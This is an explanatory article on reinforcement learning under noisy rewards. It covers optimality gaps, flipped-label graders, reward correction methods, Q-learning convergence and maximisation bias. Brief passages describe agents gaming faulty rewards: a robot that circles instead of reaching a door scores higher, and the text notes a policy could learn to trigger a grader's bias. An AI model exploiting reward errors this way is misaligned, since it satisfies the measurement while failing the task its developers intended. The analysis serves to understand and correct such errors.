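# Noisy Rewards and the True Objective in Reinforcement Learning

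## What is a reinforcement learning agent judged by, and what does it get to see?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. Engineers have used it to play backgammon and Go, control robots, place advertisements and, more recently, train language models. At each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. The goal is to find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over the long run. Because rewards depend partly on chance, the agent is judged by its long-run reward averaged over many runs, but it sees only individual rewards.

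### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and two probability distributions that belong to the environment, meaning everything outside the agent. The transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward distribution gives the chance of each possible reward after action a in state s, with mean r(s, a). "Markov" means that both distributions depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of drug treatment, where each patient is one episode, or complete run. The state could be the patient's current readings, the action a choice of drug, and the reward a measure of improvement.

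A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. When the agent follows π through an episode of H steps, it collects rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_H, and their sum is the sampled return. A second episode under the same policy will usually give a different sum. The policy may itself choose at random, the environment may move to different states, and the same action in the same state may pay differently. The expected return averages over all of this:

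V(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ], with every action chosen by π.

If a task has no natural end, the sum of rewards can grow without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, keeps the sum finite and favours early rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. V(π) is still an average over runs, but of the discounted sum.

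Papers use "return" on its own for two different quantities. Murphy means the sum of rewards along one run, while Dann and colleagues mean the expectation of that sum.

The same definitions cover a language model that answers a question once. Murphy treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, and the episode then ends. V(π) is then the model's average score over the prompts it might receive and the responses it might write.

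An optimal policy π* is one with the highest expected return, and the other measures of success follow from it:

- optimality gap of π = V(π*) − V(π)
- regret over K episodes = [V(π*) − V(π₁)] + [V(π*) − V(π₂)] + … + [V(π*) − V(π_K)]

Here π₁, …, π_K are the policies that a learning algorithm plays in successive episodes, so regret is the total expected return lost by not knowing the best policy from the start. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper, still uses this definition. Other papers, such as *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), use "regret" for the gap of a single policy. That paper points out that V(π*) is a constant, so shrinking the gap and raising the expected return are the same task.

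However, they require different knowledge. To improve, an agent only needs to know that one policy earns more than another. To calculate the gap, someone also has to know V(π*). For example, a policy with an expected return of 7 is optimal if no policy can earn more, but poor if another could earn 70.

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the average sum of rewards, which is an instance of what decision theorists call the maximum expected utility principle. In high-stakes uses, a designer may prefer a criterion that accounts for how much the sum varies. Dann and colleagues mention conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes.

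### Why the gap stays hidden

Dann and colleagues write that while an algorithm is running, the optimality gaps "are hidden and the algorithm only observes the sum of rewards", which is one sample of the policy's expected return. They conclude that nobody knows at that moment whether the algorithm is playing a good or bad policy.

Chance alone can make the sampled return differ considerably from the expected return. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and each step gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected return is 10, but the standard deviation of the sampled return is about 2.2, so totals of 8 or 13 are common. The sampled return still equals V(π) on average, so averaging it over enough episodes under one fixed policy would give V(π) to any desired accuracy. A proof in *Closing the Log Gap* uses the same fact when it replaces V(π) with the sum of rewards along the run.

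A learning algorithm rarely keeps one policy for that long. It may change its policy after every episode, leaving it with a single sample from each. Dann and colleagues point out that performance also often drops sharply when the agent starts to explore an unfamiliar part of the state space. A low total may therefore reflect bad luck or a bad policy, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. Conversely, knowing V(π) exactly would not let anyone predict the next episode's rewards with any precision.

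This sampling would be unnecessary if the environment's two distributions were known and there were few states. One could then calculate both V(π) and V(π*) by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. In practice, as Murphy notes, the agent typically does not know these distributions and has to learn from what happens when it acts. Even when they are known, there may be too many states to work through one at a time. The rules of backgammon are known, for example, but the game has around 10²⁰ states.

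The remaining obstacle to measuring the gap between V(π*) and V(π) is that nobody has the policy π*, so its expected return is unknown. Running the current policy more often improves only the estimate of V(π). Trying every policy is impractical except in tiny problems. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are already 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that choose a fixed action in every state. For some algorithms, one can compute an upper bound on the gap, but this shows only how large the gap could be.

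Regret does not solve this problem, because it is a sum of hidden gaps. A guarantee on the sum also does not determine the size of each gap. A regret of 100 over 1,000 episodes could mean a gap of 0.1 in every episode, or a gap of 1 in 100 episodes and none in the other 900. The difference matters if each episode is one patient's treatment, because the loss could be spread evenly across all the patients or fall entirely on a tenth of them.

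In supervised learning, each training example comes with its correct answer. If a program labels a photograph "cat" and the recorded answer is "dog", that one comparison shows both that the program was wrong and what the right label was. The best possible score is also known, because no program can do better than zero errors if the recorded answers are right. In reinforcement learning, a reward scores the action that the agent took and contains no direct information about the actions it did not take. If a patient improves by 0.7 on one drug, nobody learns what the other drug would have done for that patient, or whether 0.7 was the best result available. The agent has to try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are, and it gives up some reward when they are.

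One response to the hidden environment is to change the criterion. Murphy describes the Bayesian version of the problem, in which the designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face, and looks for the learning algorithm with the highest expected return averaged over that prior. The designer can in principle calculate this average before the agent acts. But the result depends on a prior that may describe the world badly, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. For n options that each either give a reward or don't, over h rounds, the number of possible states of knowledge grows as h²ⁿ. The gap in the agent's actual environment also remains unknown.

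### Distance in value and distance in behaviour

It is tempting to think of a near-optimal policy as one that acts almost like the optimal policy. The optimality gap measures something else, namely how much reward the differences cost. An identity in Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, shows how the two are related. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return obtainable from state s onwards, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The shortfall of an action is then

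gap(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The optimality gap of a policy is the expected sum of the shortfalls along its own path:

V(π*) − V(π) = E[ gap(s₁, a₁) + gap(s₂, a₂) + … + gap(s_H, a_H) ], with states and actions generated by π.

The proof uses the definition of Q*(s, a), which is the mean reward r(s, a) plus the expected value of V* at the next state. The expected shortfall at step h is therefore the expected value of V*(s_h) minus the reward at that step minus V*(s_{h+1}). Summing over the steps cancels every V* term after the first, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves V*(s₁), the best possible expected return from the starting state, minus the expected sum of the rewards that π collects.

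A mistake thus counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches the state where it makes the mistake, and to how much reward it loses there. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP that has two decision points. With numbers filled in, going left at the first fork ends the episode with a reward of 0.91, while going right leads to a second fork, where left gives a reward of 0.01 and right gives none. Take the policy "left, left" as the reference. The policy "left, right" disagrees with it at one of the two forks but has a value gap of zero, because it never reaches the second fork and so still earns 0.91. The policy "right, left" also disagrees at one fork, but it earns 0.01, a value gap of 0.90.

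(Theorists often reserve the word "optimal" for policies that choose a best action in every state, including states they never visit. On that stricter usage "left, right" is not optimal. Judged by V(π), it is as good as any policy can be.)

The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. The car is going to crash, and how it steers afterwards changes the damage only slightly, so nearly all the loss comes from one action. Conversely, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerry Tesauro presented in 1992, may have misjudged a large share of all possible positions and still played with exceptional skill, because those positions do not come up in games between experts.

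Agreement with an expert can be misleading for a related reason. In behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, error is usually measured on the states the expert visited. Murphy warns that a policy with low error on those states may still do badly when it is run, because its own actions determine which states come next. For example, a policy might depart from the expert with probability 0.01 at each step of a 100-step task and be unable to recover. It would agree with the expert 99% of the time on the expert's states, but complete the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

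Both extremes are easy to produce with language models. If the reward for solving a mathematics problem depends only on whether the final answer is correct, two solutions with almost no sentences in common can both earn 1. Changing a single digit of a correct answer reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

### An example with two options

The simplest setting in which all of these quantities appear is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. It has one state and two actions, and each round is an episode of one step. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

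The policy "always A" has an expected return of 0.6 and is optimal. The policy "always B" has an expected return of 0.5, so its optimality gap is 0.1, and over 1,000 rounds its regret is 100. A policy that chooses A with probability p has a gap of 0.1 × (1 − p). "Always A" and "always B" choose different actions in every round, but their expected returns differ by only 0.1 per round. If B also gave a reward with probability 0.6, their expected returns would be equal.

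An agent that does not know the two probabilities sees only zeros and ones. No single reward is ever equal to 0.6 or 0.5, and no single comparison between the options ever comes out at 0.1. Suppose the agent tries each option once:

| A pays | B pays | Probability | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | tie |
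| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | tie |

After the trial, the better option, A, is ahead with probability 0.30, the worse one is ahead with probability 0.20, and they tie with probability 0.50. The payouts vary by chance but are recorded correctly; a faulty counter that recorded some zeros as ones would raise a different problem. Even so, an agent that commits to whichever option is ahead, and tosses a coin after a tie, chooses A only 55% of the time. Its expected gap is 0.045 per round, compared with 0.05 for an agent that tosses the coin without trying either option.

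## Which errors in the reward average out, and which change what is learned?

The two-armed bandit paid out at random, but its counter recorded every payout correctly. Rewards often come from less reliable sources, such as a robot's sensors, a human rater or a program that checks answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) lists three causes of error: physical conditions such as temperature and lighting, instructors who judge the same behaviour very differently, and adversaries who tamper with the signal.

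The effect of a reward error depends on its average for each state and action, not on its source. Suppose a robot's sensor reads too high in bright light and too low in dim light. If the light changes from hour to hour regardless of what the robot does, the high and low readings cancel over time. But if one of the robot's two routes runs through a sunlit room, the robot gets slightly too much reward on every trip along that route, and making more trips doesn't correct the error.

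| Source | Example | Average error | Effect on the ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the environment | The same drug helps one patient more than the next | None, because the reward is correct | None |
| Zero-mean measurement noise | A scale reads too high as often as too low, by the same amounts | Zero for every state and action | None |
| Flipped labels at constant rates | A checker rejects 20% of successes, whatever produced them | Depends on the true reward | Usually none, but differences shrink |
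| Systematic error | A sensor reads too high on one route | Depends on the state or action | Can reverse it |

### Why zero-mean noise leaves the ranking alone

Let b(s, a) be the average of the observed reward minus the true reward after action a in state s. The expected return that the learner would measure is then

V_obs(π) = V(π) + E[ b(s₁, a₁) + b(s₂, a₂) + … + b(s_H, a_H) ], with states and actions generated by π.

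Each observed reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even if errors at different steps are related. The mean error for a given state and action is b(s, a). The errors don't change which states the policy π visits, because a recording error does not affect the environment and π chooses its actions from the state alone.

If the noise has zero mean for every state and action, b is zero everywhere and V_obs(π) = V(π) for every policy. The ranking of policies, the optimality gaps and the optimal policy all stay the same, even if the noise is large or varies more in some states than in others. A zero average over the whole record is not enough. If an instrument scores Option A 0.1 too low and Option B 0.1 too high, its errors cancel for a learner that plays both equally often, but A appears to be worth 0.5 instead of 0.6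 and B 0.6 instead of 0.5, which reverses their ranking.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this argument. The experiment added zero-mean noise to the rewards of four simulated robots and trained each with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The running robot HalfCheetah scored 2,736 on average with the noise and 2,621 without it, and two other robots also learned well. The fourth, a robot arm, did worse with the noise, scoring −10.1 compared with −4.9 without it. Zero-mean noise doesn't change the objective, but it can make the objective harder to optimize with a limited number of samples.

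### Where the argument fails

The proof concerns averages, so it does not apply to a criterion that depends on how returns are spread. Suppose policy X always earns a true return of 10 and policy Y always earns 9. X's recorded return is off by +4 or −4 with equal probability, while Y's is exact. The averages are still 10 and 9, but the average over the worst half of the recorded returns is 6 for X and 9 for Y. A designer who uses that criterion would pick Y, which is worse in every run. The recorded returns would be the same if X's true return were 14 half the time and 6 otherwise, and then a cautious designer would have good reason to prefer Y.

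Nonlinear transformations of the reward cause similar trouble. Designers often shrink large rewards so that one algorithm can handle games with very different score scales. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, clips every reward to lie between −1 and 1. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2022), in *Conjugated Discrete Distributions for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, warn that clipping can drastically change the problem and its solution. Suppose a lottery pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, while an alternative always pays 1.5. The lottery is better because it averages 2. After clipping, the lottery averages 0.2 and the alternative pays 1, so the ranking reverses.

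Another technique leaves the rewards unchanged and compresses the estimated values, using a function close to √(1 + x) − 1 for positive x. This provably preserves the optimal policy when nothing in the environment is random, but Lindenberg and colleagues proved that the guarantee does not extend to random outcomes. It fails for the lottery, whose compressed outcomes average 0.46, while the sure payment compresses to 0.58. To fix this, they learn the whole distribution of compressed returns and undo the compression on each possible outcome before averaging.

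Measurement noise can cause the same problem. If a true reward of 0.9 is measured with an error of +0.5 or −0.5, each equally likely, clipping turns 1.4 into 1 but leaves 0.4 unchanged. The average falls to 0.7, below that of an option that always gives a reward of exactly 0.8.

### Flipped labels

Errors in a yes-or-no reward rarely have zero mean, because a grader can only mark a success down and a failure up. Let FP be the false positive rate, the share of failures that the grader accepts, and FN the false negative rate, the share of successes that it rejects. Suppose that both rates are the same for every state and action. A true reward of 1 then appears as 1 with probability 1 − FN, and a true reward of 0 appears as 1 with probability FP. For a true reward r,

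expected observed reward = r × (1 − FN) + (1 − r) × FP = FP + J × r, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls J Youden's index. J equals 1 for a perfect grader. At 0, the grader accepts failures at the same rate as successes, so its verdicts contain no information. Below 0, it accepts failures at a higher rate, which reverses the ranking. The same boundary at J = 0 appears when developers train language models with faulty graders.

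The relation is linear, so it also holds for averages. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. Option A, which succeeds 60% of the time, has an average observed reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52. Option B, which succeeds 50% of the time, has an average of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. A's lead shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07, and the agent that commits after one try of each option now picks A 53.5% of the time, down from 55%.

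The smaller gap also matters when the agent weighs the reward against a penalty that the flips do not shrink. Suppose that each use of A carries a penalty of 0.08. A is then truly worth 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52, which is more than B's 0.50. In the observed rewards, A is worth 0.52 − 0.08 = 0.44 and B is worth 0.45, so the agent chooses B. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models. When a fixed penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point, flips lower the success rate at which training settles.

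The constant FP causes a different problem in tasks whose length depends on the policy. If every step gives a yes-or-no reward,

V_obs(π) = FP × (expected number of steps) + J × V(π).

When all episodes have the same length, the first term is the same for every policy and does not affect the ranking. Otherwise, it favours policies that prolong the episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a door, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. A robot that walks there in two steps has a true return of 1 and an observed expected return of 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9. A robot that circles for 20 steps and never arrives has a true return of 0 and an observed expected return of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The policy that never reaches the door ranks higher, even though the grader's error rates are the same at every step and J is well above zero. A constant error of −0.1 per step would instead favour policies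 that end the episode early.

### An error that favours one option

Suppose a grader accepts 30% of B's failures and makes no other mistakes. A's apparent success rate is still 0.60, but B's becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The next table compares this grader with the earlier ones. The last two columns give the approximate chance that a learner picks A if it tries each option the number of times in the column heading and then chooses the one with the higher observed average.

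| Grader | A looks like | B looks like | Picks A after 100 tries each | Picks A after 1,000 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.60 | 0.50 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% false positives and 20% false negatives for both options | 0.52 | 0.45 | 84% | 99.9% |
| Accepts 30% of B's failures | 0.60 | 0.65 | 23% | 1% |

More data makes up for the smaller gap when the flip rates are constant. But with the grader that favours B, the learner's estimates converge on 0.60 and 0.65, so more data makes it more likely to choose the wrong option. This kind of error is even worse if the policy can learn to trigger it.

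The observed rewards alone cannot reveal the problem, because an accurate grader would also produce averages of 0.60 and 0.65 if B really were better. Wang, Liu and Li discuss a more general result from 2017, in which Everitt and colleagues proved that, without any assumption about the corruption, some corruption can mislead any agent. Every method of repair therefore depends on an assumption about how the errors arise.

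### Undoing the flips

If the designer knows the two flip rates and they really are constant, the formula for the observed reward can be run backwards. Wang and colleagues adapted this idea from supervised learning with mislabelled examples. For a reward of 0 or 1, their method replaces each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J.

In the example, the corrected reward is (observed reward − 0.1) / 0.7, so an observed 1 counts as 1.29 and an observed 0 as −0.14. After a true success, the learner receives 1.29 with probability 0.8 and −0.14 with probability 0.2, which averages to 1. After a true failure, it receives 1.29 with probability 0.1 and −0.14 with probability 0.9, which averages to 0. The corrected reward is unbiased because its average equals the true reward in both cases.

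The drawback is higher variance. For Option A, the variance of a single reward rises from 0.24 to 0.51, and it grows without limit as J approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy, and the errors multiply that bound by 1/J², or about 2 in this example.

The correction does not help a learner that only has to choose between A and B, because it shifts and stretches both records in the same way, increasing the noise and the gap by the same factor. It does help when the constant or the scale matters. For example, the corrected returns average 0 for the circling robot and 1 for the direct robot, which are the correct values. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, point out that some training methods for language models cancel the correction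 by recentring and rescaling the rewards within each group of answers.

The same formula cannot correct the grader's bias toward B, because applying one pair of error rates to both options keeps their observed order. With B's own rates, the correction would give (0.65 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.5, but finding those rates would require checking B's results independently. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders' error rates vary with an answer's content, and that their correction then removes only part of the bias.

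For rewards with more than two levels, Wang, Liu and Li collect the flip probabilities in a confusion matrix C. The entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing level k when the true level is j. If R is the list of reward levels, the corrected levels are C⁻¹R. With two levels, the determinant of C is J.

With three or more reward levels, constant flip rates can reverse the ranking of two options even in a task of fixed length. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and an instrument records a 3 as 0 in 40% of cases and makes no other errors. An option that always gives 3 then has an observed average of 1.8, which is lower than the 2 observed for an option that always gives 2. The correction counts every observed 3 as 5 and leaves 0 and 2 unchanged, which restores the first option's average to 0.6 × 5 = 3.

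Designers seldom know the error rates, so the method can also estimate them by majority vote. For each state and action, it treats the most frequently observed reward as the true one and counts the others as errors. This works only if the true reward for that state and action never varies. If it does vary, an option with an average observed reward of 0.52 could succeed 60% of the time under the faulty grader or 52% of the time under a perfect one, and the record of zeros and ones would look the same.

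Wang, Liu and Li tested the correction on small control tasks and Atari games. In CartPole, a program earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. They changed some of these rewards to −1. When they changed 70% of them, the average observed reward was 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so dropping the pole quickly gave the highest observed return. J was still positive, at 0.3, because there were no true −1s to misrecord, but the constant error added at each step made the average observed reward negative. DQN scored 17.2 with the observed rewards, 185.8 after correction with known error rates and 189.3 with estimated rates.

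With 10% of the rewards changed, the correction mattered much less. Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that estimates the value of each action, scored 170.0 without the correction and 165.8 with it when the noise rates were known. Smoothing the observed rewards with a running average, which helps against zero-mean noise, generally failed to produce an optimal policy in CartPole.

In five Atari games at a noise level of 0.3, correcting the rewards with estimated noise rates raised the average score by 80.8%. The score rose from 920 to 4,094 in Carnival but fell from 409 to 262 in Seaquest. Each setting had only three training runs, so the individual scores are rough.

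### Doing without the error rates

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduces a correction that doesn't require estimating the error rates. It subtracts a second observed reward, taken from a random state and action, from each observed reward. Both rewards contain the same constant FP on average, so it cancels. The difference averages J × (true reward − average true reward), which preserves the ranking of policies in tasks of fixed length if J is positive.

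However, subtracting the average is a constant shift per step. In CartPole, every true reward is 1, so full subtraction would leave an average of zero and nothing to learn from. The CartPole experiments subtracted only a fifth of the second reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, a variant of DQN scored 191.8 with this method and 185.5 without it. With 30% flipped, it scored 174.1 with the method and 177.1 without it, so the benefit was not consistent.

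The distributional reward critic of Chen and colleagues estimates the most common reward instead of correcting the average. It is a neural network that divides the range of rewards into intervals and predicts, from a state, an action and the next state, how often the observed reward falls into each one. The method treats the most probable interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. In the example with three levels, the option with a true reward of 3 is observed as 3 in 60% of cases and as 0 in 40%, so the critic would return 3 even though the average is 1.8. Because similar situations often have similar rewards, the network can also apply what it learns in one state to others.

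The basic version must be given the range of rewards and the number of intervals, but not the error rates. A general version estimates the range from recent rewards. To set the number of intervals, it trains several critics, each with a different number, and finds the point where adding intervals stops increasing their prediction error.

Both versions require the true reward to be the one observed most often for each state and action. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this assumption "mode-preserving" and proves that under it the critic recovers the true reward exactly, given unlimited samples, a large enough network and the right intervals.

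A positive J does not guarantee this. If a grader rejects 60% of successes and accepts no failures, J is 0.4 and the averages stay in the right order, but most successes are recorded as failures. The critic also discards real randomness in the payouts unless the next state reveals the outcome. With the grader that favours B, 1 is the most common observation for both options, so the critic would rate A and B as equal.

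Chen and colleagues tested the critic on the four simulated robots with artificial errors that moved between 10% and 70% of the rewards into other intervals. The general version scored best, or within 5% of the best, in 44 of 48 settings. With 16 intervals and 70% of the rewards moved, plain PPO scored 165 on HalfCheetah and the general critic scored 2,054, compared with 2,621 for PPO on clean rewards. With only six intervals, the critic's score fell to 540. The misplaced rewards are then spread over fewer wrong intervals, so one of these is more likely to receive about as many rewards as the true one.

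## How does averaging noisy rewards lead to a good policy, and why does it overestimate?

When the errors in the reward have zero mean, a learner can recover an option's true value by averaging. It doesn't need to store the rewards to do this. Let Q be the current estimate of an option's mean reward and r the reward from the nth try. The new average is

Q ← Q + (1/n) × (r − Q).

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value of Q. The difference r − Q is the old estimate's error in predicting the latest reward. The factor 1/n is the step size, the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. If Option A from the two-armed bandit gives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1, the estimate is 1 after the first reward, then 0.5, 0.67 and finally 0.75, which is the ordinary average of the four rewards.

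Upward and downward moves in the estimate for option A balance only at the option's true mean, 0.6. At that value, a reward of 1 raises the estimate by 0.4 times the step size, with probability 0.6, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.6 times the step size, with probability 0.4, so the average change is zero. From any other value, the estimate moves toward 0.6 on average.

### How large the steps should be

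Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, studied a more general version of this problem. An experimenter wants to find the setting at which the average response of some process reaches a given level, but sees only individual noisy responses. Their method changes the setting a little after each response, by less and less as the experiment goes on. Estimating a mean reward is the special case in which the setting is the estimate and the response is its error. Statisticians call the whole family of methods stochastic approximation. If αₙ is the nth step size, the standard conditions for the estimate to converge are

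α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

The first condition lets the estimate move far enough to correct any starting value. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on violate it because they add up to only about 0.64, so half of the initial error remains however many rewards arrive. The second condition makes the effect of the noise die out. Each step adds variance in proportion to the square of its size, so if the squares have a finite sum, the total variance added by later steps shrinks to zero. The ordinary average meets both conditions because its step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit, while their squares add up to about 1.64.

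A constant step size violates the second condition. With a step size of 0.1, each new reward gets a weight of 0.1 and the weights of all earlier rewards shrink by a tenth. In the long run, the estimate is about as precise as an average of 19 rewards. Even after a million tries, the estimate for Option A still fluctuates around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

A constant step size helps the estimate keep up when rewards change. Suppose that after 1,000 tries Option A's success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.3, which makes it worse than Option B at 0.5. On average, the estimate with a constant step size of 0.1 falls below 0.5 after four more tries. The ordinary average takes 500 because it gives each old reward as much weight as each new one. Such changes are routine in reinforcement learning even when the environment stays the same. The value of a state depends on what the agent does next,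 so it changes as the policy improves.

### Learning from the next estimate

In a task with many steps, the learner could average whole sampled returns in the same way. It would have to wait until the end of each episode, and each return would carry the noise of every later step. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after a single step instead. Let V(s) now be the estimated return from state s onwards under the current policy. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

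V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

The target is r + γV(s′). It uses the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards from the rest of the episode, which reduces the noise but introduces any error in that estimate.

This update evaluates the policy that the agent is following. To find the best policy, Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and updates one entry after each step:

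Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The correct values Q*(s, a) satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average over s′ of max Q*(s′, a′)),

with the average weighted by the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The agent doesn't know r(s, a) or these probabilities. But the reward it receives is a sample with mean r(s, a), and the state it reaches is a sample from P. If the table is held fixed, the target therefore equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation on average, with the current estimates in place of Q*.

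Those estimates are wrong at first, so the targets are wrong too, even on average. Discounting shrinks this error. If every entry in the table is within d of its correct value, the largest entry in the next state is also within d of the correct maximum, and multiplying by γ reduces the error to at most γd. Averaging the targets therefore brings the table to within γd of the correct values, then γ²d, and so on.

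Here is an example with γ = 0.9 and a constant step size of 0.5. An agent stands outside a room that contains Options A and B. Entering gives no reward, and choosing an option ends the episode. The correct value of entering is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and all estimates start at 0.

| Episode | Target for entering | New estimate for entering | Option tried | Reward | New estimate for that option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
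| 1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.225 | B | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.338 | A | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.394 | | | |

Each update carries information back by one step, so the first reward reaches the estimate for entering only in the second episode. In the fourth episode, the estimate for A has just fallen to 0.25, but the target for entering is still 0.45 because the maximum has switched to B. Good luck on either option raises the target, while bad luck on one may leave it unchanged.

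### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-learning* (1992) that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry in the table;
- the rewards are bounded, and γ is less than 1;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the step sizes used for each entry meet both of the conditions above.

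The proof also covers undiscounted tasks in which every policy eventually reaches an end state. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), Tsitsiklis showed that Q-learning is a form of stochastic approximation in which the Bellman equation takes the place of the unknown average response. This let him prove convergence for more irregular orders of updating.

Once the table is correct, choosing the action with the largest entry in each state is an optimal policy. The agent never has to estimate V(π*) − V(π) to find it. However, the theorem concerns observed rewards, so a systematic error in them would make the table converge to the correct values for the wrong objective. The theorem also does not cover how the agent should choose which actions to try, and it gives no limit on how long convergence takes. Convergence can be extremely slow with step sizes of 1/n. Slightly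 larger step sizes, such as 1/n^0.8, also meet both conditions and have much better guarantees.

Most practical tasks have too many states for a table, so developers train a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), and the first condition no longer holds. An update for one state now changes the estimates for others, including those used in the next target, and the network may be unable to represent the correct values exactly. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, noted that learning sometimes failed even when the network could represent a good solution.

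DQN, the Atari-playing algorithm, steadies training in two ways. It stores past experience and trains on random samples from it, which breaks up the runs of similar situations that occur during play. It also computes targets with a separate target network, a copy of the main network that it updates only every 10,000 steps. Neither method restores the guarantee. *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation* points out one problem they don't fix, which comes from the maximum in the target.

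### Why the largest estimate is too large

Suppose ten options each pay 1 with probability 0.5, and a learner tries each of them 20 times. Each average is an unbiased estimate of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.112, but the largest of the ten averages is typically about 0.67. If the learner takes that average as the value of the best option, it overestimates the value because it selected the option with the luckiest results. Reinforcement learning researchers call this maximisation bias.

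*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. If an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for up to ten equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The next table applies such figures to options with a true value of 0.5.

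| Number of options | Excess of the largest estimate, in standard deviations | Largest estimate after 20 tries each | Largest estimate after 2,000 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.67 | 0.517 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.73 | 0.523 |

More data reduces the bias, but only with the square root of the number of tries. More options increase it, at a diminishing rate.

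Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the true value of the chosen option, even when the options aren't equally good. The highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the truly best option. That second estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals the best true value, which is at least as large as the true value of whichever option the learner picked.

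The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from the original figure of 0.22. At twice that separation, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.21 standard deviations.

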